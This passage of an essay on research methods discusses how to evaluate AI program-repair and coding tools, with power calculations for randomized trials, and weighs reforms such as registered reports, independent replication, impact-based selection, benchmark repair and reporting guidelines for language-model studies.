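Field results are harder to check when they rely on confidential data than results on a public benchmark, which may measure the wrong thing but which anyone can rerun. He and his colleagues published their analysis code but couldn't name the company or share its data. METR had unusually close access when it assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found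 most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

The tools also change during a study. The company in He and colleagues' study introduced Claude Code around July 2025 and dropped Cursor, another AI coding tool, in February 2026, with three major model releases in between. By the time a university group has obtained ethical approval, recruited participants and published a paper, developers may be using different tools. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact model behind every result and keeping one open-weight model unchanged throughout, which helps them distinguish changes in the model from changes in how people work.

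Comparing two techniques avoids some of these difficulties, because every developer gets help and nobody needs to reveal a company's code. The invented repair group could build a bot for open-source projects whose maintainers agree to take part. For each new bug, the bot would choose at random between last year's tool and the new technique, both using the same language model. Maintainers would review the patch without knowing which method produced it, and the group would record whether they merged it.

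The group's map shows where to run this trial. In projects with three or more similar past fixes, the new technique fixed 29% of bugs and the old tool 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such rates, p and q, each method needs about

7.84 × [p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q)] / (p − q)²

bugs. That is about 160 if maintainers merge every patch that passes the tests. If they merge only half, as METR's maintainers roughly did, the rates fall to 14.5% and 8%, and each method needs about 370 bugs. Forty projects with 20 bugs each would supply enough. Testing the overall gain, 23.0% against 21.5%, would take about 12,000 bugs per method even if maintainers merged every passing patch.

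## Changing what reviewers and venues reward

A researcher who follows the advice so far may have a harder time getting published. Repeated runs cost money and can make a small gain disappear, and a table of failures gives a hostile reviewer evidence to use against the paper. Several groups have therefore proposed changing how conferences and journals choose papers. Of these proposals, only preregistration has been used much, and mostly in other fields.

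### Accepting a study before its results exist

In its simplest form, preregistration means putting a dated research plan online before running the study. Journals usually go further and use registered reports, which reviewers judge in two stages, as Ernst and Baldassarre (2023) explain in *Registered reports in software engineering*. At stage 1, researchers submit five or six pages with their questions, methods and planned analysis. If reviewers find the question important and the plan sound, they give it "in-principle acceptance". The researchers then run the study. At stage 2, reviewers mainly check that the researchers followed the plan and justified any changes, and they don't reject the paper because its results are disappointing.

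This should stop researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the best one, or from inventing a hypothesis to fit the results. The doctoral student with 20 variants of an idea would have to name one in advance, or state how she will choose one. It should also get negative results published more often.

There is some evidence that registered reports make negative results more likely to be published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

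A simple calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a share h of the hypotheses are true, the share of positive results is

0.8 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h).

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the studies would succeed. Unless psychologists' studies are far more sensitive than this, many failures must have gone unpublished or been turned into successes during the analysis. On the same assumptions, a 44% success rate would mean that about half the hypotheses were true, which is much more plausible. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may have saved their riskier ideas for registered reports.

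The Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR) introduced registered reports to software engineering in 2020, in partnership with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. By late 2022, MSR and two other conferences had accepted 31 plans, and the journal had published six of the finished studies. The journal's *Special Issue on Registered Reports* has since grown to at least 23 articles, whereas the three leading conferences published 769 papers in 2025. After the first round, Ernst and Baldassarre surveyed authors and reviewers. All 25 respondents said they would submit to such a track again, although six were uncomfortable with letting an accepted plan lead to a journal paper.

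The format suits confirmatory studies, which test a fixed hypothesis, better than exploratory ones. The *Call for Registrations* for ICSME 2026, a software maintenance conference, offers in-principle acceptance only to confirmatory studies. It classes a new generative-AI technique for predicting vulnerabilities as exploratory, because nobody knows yet whether the technique beats an older approach. An exploratory plan can get at most "continuity acceptance", which means that reviewers like the plan but will scrutinize the results.

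This rule makes sense while a technique's designers are still changing it. Once they have stopped, not knowing whether it will outperform the alternatives is a poor reason to withhold a promise to publish, because the test is run to find that out. The rule also excludes the papers whose authors are under the most pressure to show a gain.

Böhme helped set up a more generous scheme at the journal *TOSEM*, which *TOPLAS*, a programming-languages journal, has also adopted. Authors submit a full paper about their technique without the results. At stage 1, reviewers decide whether the technique is new and significant and whether the planned experiment could support the claims. The International Fuzzing Workshop used similar criteria in 2024, and according to its call for papers, acceptance was "explicitly not" based on the strength of preliminary results. Authors whose plans the 2026 Fuzzing Workshop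 accepted can continue to stage 2 at *TOSEM*, where reviewers also examine their code and data. One of that year's plans, *The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, 2026), is to study how reliable the standard fuzzing benchmarks are. Such a study has no performance improvement to report, so it benefits when reviewers judge the question before the results.

Preregistration is easier to abuse in benchmark research than in most medical trials because the data already exist. A group can run its experiment on Defects4J, see that its method won, and then "preregister" the experiment. Reviewers can prevent this by requiring some test problems that don't exist yet, such as bugs that developers report after the plan is accepted.

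Delay is harder to avoid. Plans for ICSME were due on May 11, 2026, and responses came on June 19. The full papers are due by September 11, 2027, by which time newer language models will probably have replaced the ones in the plans. A plan could instead give a rule for choosing the model, such as "the highest-scoring open-weight model available on the day we start".

Publication is also less certain than promised. SANER, another software maintenance conference, warned authors in 2025 that publication after stage 2 is "not guaranteed by default". Ernst and Baldassarre write in one place that stage 2 papers have typically needed only minor revisions, and in another that they have nearly always needed major ones. The process also takes more reviewing, and editors in the field already struggle to find reviewers. SANER aims for four reviewers at stage 1 and three at stage 2.

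### Letting other groups run the test

Even with a registered report, the people who invented a technique still test it. Massacci and Mbaka want to separate the two jobs by replacing the ordinary conference paper with two kinds of paper. A "registered proposal" would present a new idea and a detailed plan for testing it, including criteria for suitable test data. The following year, anyone could submit a short "results report" on an experiment that follows the plan. Both would appear in the main part of the conference, so a researcher could build a career on testing other people's ideas.

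The inventors could also submit a results report, but acceptance would not be guaranteed. Reviewers could no longer demand a different method at that point, because they could have asked for one when they reviewed the proposal. Massacci and Mbaka would bet money that most tests by outsiders will fail to confirm the inventors' expectations. They suggest that industry should pay attention to ideas that two independent groups have confirmed, much as the internet standards body has looked for two independent working implementations.

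Requiring two successes is sensible, because a popular idea would attract many tests. Suppose ten groups test a useless technique and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it works. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The chance of at least two is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 9%.

This protection depends on readers knowing about the eight or nine failures, so the conference would have to publish those as well.

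Researchers may not bother to test an unpopular idea, and testing someone else's technique can take a great deal of work. *From Papers to Progress* (Cusati and Brown, 2026) cites an attempt to run 131 research tools from two leading conferences. Only 76 worked, after thousands of hours of effort. A technique proposed without working code would be even harder to test, and if the test failed, the inventors could blame the testers' implementation.

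Massacci and Mbaka report no trial of their scheme, but there is evidence that independent tests are worth having. Cusati and Brown also cite large replication projects in which 39 of 100 psychology experiments and 22 of 67 economics studies were successfully replicated. In software testing, *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing research, tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and found several deficiencies. A conference could try the idea without abolishing anything by reserving one session for results reports on the previous year's papers.

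### Selecting work that people already use

Mockus and colleagues propose that conferences review papers after the work has had time to make an impact. Committees now have to guess whether a new technique will matter. Instead, researchers would release papers and tools online as soon as they were ready, and later submit the paper to a conference with an "impact statement". This might list companies that had adopted the tool, projects that had built on it, citations, and attempts to replicate the results, including failed ones. Other researchers could publicly support the work or criticize it in signed comments. The committee would then choose the work that most deserved discussion.

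This would correct a weakness of benchmark papers, since the statement would contain little if a tool beat its rivals by two points but nobody wanted it. It would also replace some rushed reviews with the opinions of people who cared enough to try the tool.

Mockus and colleagues worry that selection could become a popularity contest, because senior researchers at rich institutions get attention more easily. They propose comparing papers of similar age, using a fixed template for impact statements to limit marketing, giving weight to replications and critical reviews, and seeking out good work by less visible authors.

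These safeguards help only partly. Suppose two tools are equally good, and 1% of the developers who hear about each one start using it. If a famous laboratory reaches 50,000 developers and a small university group reaches 500, the first tool gets 500 users and the second gets five. Comparing papers of the same age doesn't remove that difference. A committee could ask what share of people who tried the tool kept using it, but with five users that figure would mean little.

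Citations have the same problem. Menzies and colleagues studied the researchers who wrote the most cited software engineering papers from 2013 to 2023. A pattern in which well-cited researchers attract still more citations fit the data better than one based on merit alone. Other processes can produce a similar pattern, so this is only suggestive, but it gives a committee reason to be careful with citation counts.

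Use is also an imperfect sign of value. Developers may adopt a tool because it comes free with their editor, and some valuable research, such as a demonstration that a popular benchmark is broken, has no users in the ordinary sense. Nobody has yet tested whether committees that wait for evidence of impact choose better papers. Awards for influential older papers already rely on similar evidence, and they don't require a doctoral student to wait two years for a first publication.

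### Credit for repairing benchmarks

Menzies and colleagues would change the criteria for acceptance instead of the timing. In their imagined history, an alliance of journals adopts "Catalyst Criteria" in 2027 and stops rewarding papers that offer only a minor percentage gain over an existing baseline. To be accepted, a paper has to do something more, such as:

- try a new task or a messier, more realistic setting,
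- use a benchmark to disprove something that researchers widely believe,
- improve a benchmark's data, tools or organisation.

The editors speak for themselves, not for their journals, and an imagined history is not evidence that the criteria work. But there is good evidence that benchmark repair is worth rewarding, since corrections to SWE-bench Verified and HumanEval both changed the rankings of the systems tested. The HumanEval repair took over 100 hours, however, and under current incentives a researcher would probably gain more by spending that time tuning a new technique.

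The criterion about new tasks is riskier. Researchers already produce hundreds of benchmarks, and most of those that Cao and colleagues examined reported no steps against contamination. If every author needs a new task to get published, journals may receive many more hastily built datasets. An editor could reduce this risk by asking for evidence that developers have the problem the new task represents.

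"Minor" is also hard to define. A one-point gain that needs no extra resources and holds across many projects can be more useful than a five-point gain from one run. A cut-off of, say, three points would also encourage authors to search for a setting that puts their gain just above it. Editors could instead ask whether the gain is larger than the noise and what readers learn from it. They would then accept a small gain with a convincing explanation and reject a large one from a lucky run.

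### Requirements for studies that use language models

The most detailed proposal leaves the publication system alone and changes what a paper has to contain. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, are a group of 22 researchers who developed eight guidelines and revised them most recently in May 2026. They mark each item as a requirement ("must") or a recommendation ("should"), and ask authors who skip a recommendation to explain why. For papers that evaluate a tool or model, the main items are:

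| Topic | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State which language model the study used, how and where | Explain its purpose and expected benefits |
| Benchmarks and metrics | Justify each choice in the paper and discuss its validity | Define the ability being measured and sort failures by type |
| Comparisons | Use suitable statistical tests, not only averages | Repeat the experiment, report the spread and justify the number of runs |
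| Baselines | – | Include a method without a language model where possible |
| Open models | Include one in any benchmarking study | Include one when evaluating a new tool |
| Human judgement | If people judge the output, define what they are judging | Use human judges where no benchmark captures the quality in question |
| Limitations | Discuss contamination, randomness and whether the results apply to other models | Justify the resources that the language model uses |
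| Records | Report the exact model version and settings, and publish the prompts | Publish the model's responses and logs of the tools an agent used |

One requirement forbids the common habit of justifying a metric solely on the grounds that earlier papers used it. If reviewers enforced this, researchers could no longer defend using BLEU to evaluate code summaries just by citing ten papers that had relied on it.

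Surprisingly, Baltes and colleagues require a statistical test for comparisons but only recommend repeated runs. A group could therefore meet the requirement by running each method once and comparing them bug by bug, even though a second run might reverse the result. Baselines without a language model are also optional, even though a shrinking share of ICSE papers on language models includes them. Baltes and colleagues have reason to be lenient, because repeated experiments use more money and energy, and some tasks have no older method. They tell reviewers to ask whether authors made "reasonable efforts" and to treat most missing information as fixable in a revision.

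Checklists can also make reviewing mechanical. SIGPLAN's *Empirical Evaluation Guidelines*, from a professional group for programming-language researchers, warn that a paper may deserve acceptance even if it misses a box or two, and may not deserve it even if it ticks every box. For example, a study could be perfectly documented but evaluate a task that nobody has in practice.

A bigger worry is that authors will ignore the guidelines. Fuzzing researchers have had detailed advice on evaluation since at least 2018, but *SoK* still found "a surprising disregard" of guidelines on statistical tests and systematic errors in papers from 2018 to 2023. Baltes and colleagues supply a checklist and instructions for reviewers, which may help, but their effect will depend on whether conferences send back papers that lack a required item.

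### More rigour or more room for ideas

These reforms have conflicting aims. Preregistration, replication and longer checklists all require more evidence, but some researchers think reviewers already ask for too much and that this keeps new ideas out.

Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers across machine learning often treat large models and complicated experiments as signs of serious work, which he calls a "complexity premium". A big laboratory can split such work among many people, but a small group with a clever idea may have to abandon the work. Reviewers might then reject the idea for lacking results on large benchmarks that are themselves unreliable. Respondents to the ICSE survey disagreed along similar lines. One complained that reviewers seize on minor flaws to reject creative papers, and that this has driven most research on AI for code to other venues. Another described replication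 as "thankless volunteer work".

By the earlier calculation, a group needs about nine runs of each method to confirm a two-point gain. With 400 bugs and two methods, that means 7,200 repair attempts, compared with 800 for one run of each. At $1 an attempt, a company would hardly notice the extra $6,400, but a doctoral student might have to give up the project.

Asking for more realistic evidence creates a second imbalance. Mockus and colleagues want researchers to use projects on the scale of Chromium, the code behind Google's browser, and want venues to stop excluding studies whose data a company can't release. Research groups with industry contacts would benefit most. Everyone else would have to trust results they couldn't check, which is the opposite of what supporters of replication want.

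Mockus and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Researchers could build "open-source twins", public projects that imitate the structure and constraints of a company's private system. They would have to show that the twin behaves like the original, or it could become another unrealistic benchmark. Further in the future, a reviewer's AI agent might run a limited set of analyses inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. That would let the reviewer confirm a calculation, but other researchers still couldn't reuse the data.

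Reviewers could resolve much of the conflict between rigour and novelty by matching the evidence they ask for to the claim. A paper that proposes an idea that might help, and a way to find out, needs a clear argument and perhaps a small experiment, while a paper that claims a new state of the art needs repeated runs and strong baselines, because readers will use the result to choose a tool or to decide what the next paper has to beat. Diaz-Rodriguez asks for small experiments that test what an idea predicts, and Massacci and Mbaka would publish the idea before anyone has tested it fully. Both proposals are compatible with strict standards for claims of superiority.

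Some of the conflict would remain. Reviewers' time is limited, so checking replications leaves them less time to read about new ideas. Authors may also state a modest claim in the paper and a bolder one in the press release. And if people cite an early idea paper as proof that the technique works, separating ideas from evidence will have achieved little.

### A two-point gain under each reform

Suppose the invented repair group improves its technique and writes a second paper. The old version fixed 92 of the 400 bugs (23.0%) and the new one fixes 100 (25.0%). The group ran each version once. The new version fixed 20 bugs that the old one missed and missed 12 that the old one fixed. Each reform would have made different demands:

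| Reform | What the group would have to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Fix the technique, bugs, baseline, number of runs and analysis | Before the experiment |
| Registered proposal | Describe the idea, a test that others can run and the kinds of bugs that qualify | A year before any results appear |
| Impact-based selection | Release the tool and collect evidence that people use it | After release, before submitting to a conference |
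| Benchmark reforms | Contribute something besides the gain | While choosing the research question |
| Language-model guidelines | Record the model, settings and prompts, justify the metric and test the difference | During the experiment and in the paper |

The language-model guidelines would change the paper least. The group would have to report a statistical test, and a 20-to-12 split gives a p-value of about 0.22. The group could still publish the paper, but could no longer present the two-point gain as an established improvement.

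With a registered report, the group would have promised to run each version nine times, preferably with some bugs that developers reported after the journal accepted the plan. If the average gain turned out to be 0.3 points, the journal should publish that result. A student in another group might then avoid spending a year on the same idea.

If the technique were published as a registered proposal, two other groups might test it the following year. One might find a three-point gain in old projects with many similar past fixes, and the other might find no gain in young projects. A developer would learn more from these two reports than from the original average, but the inventors would have to wait for the results and share the credit.

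Under impact-based selection, the two points would hardly matter. The group would release a repair bot and report a year later how many projects still used it. If only three did, the committee would have to work out whether the bot was poor or few people had heard of it.

The editors' criteria would rule out the paper as it stands. But suppose that while reading the 12 bugs that the new version missed, the group finds that five have tests that reject correct patches. It then checks the other 388 bugs and finds 25 more with the same fault. A corrected benchmark would be a good reason to publish, even if rescoring both versions erased the two-point gain.
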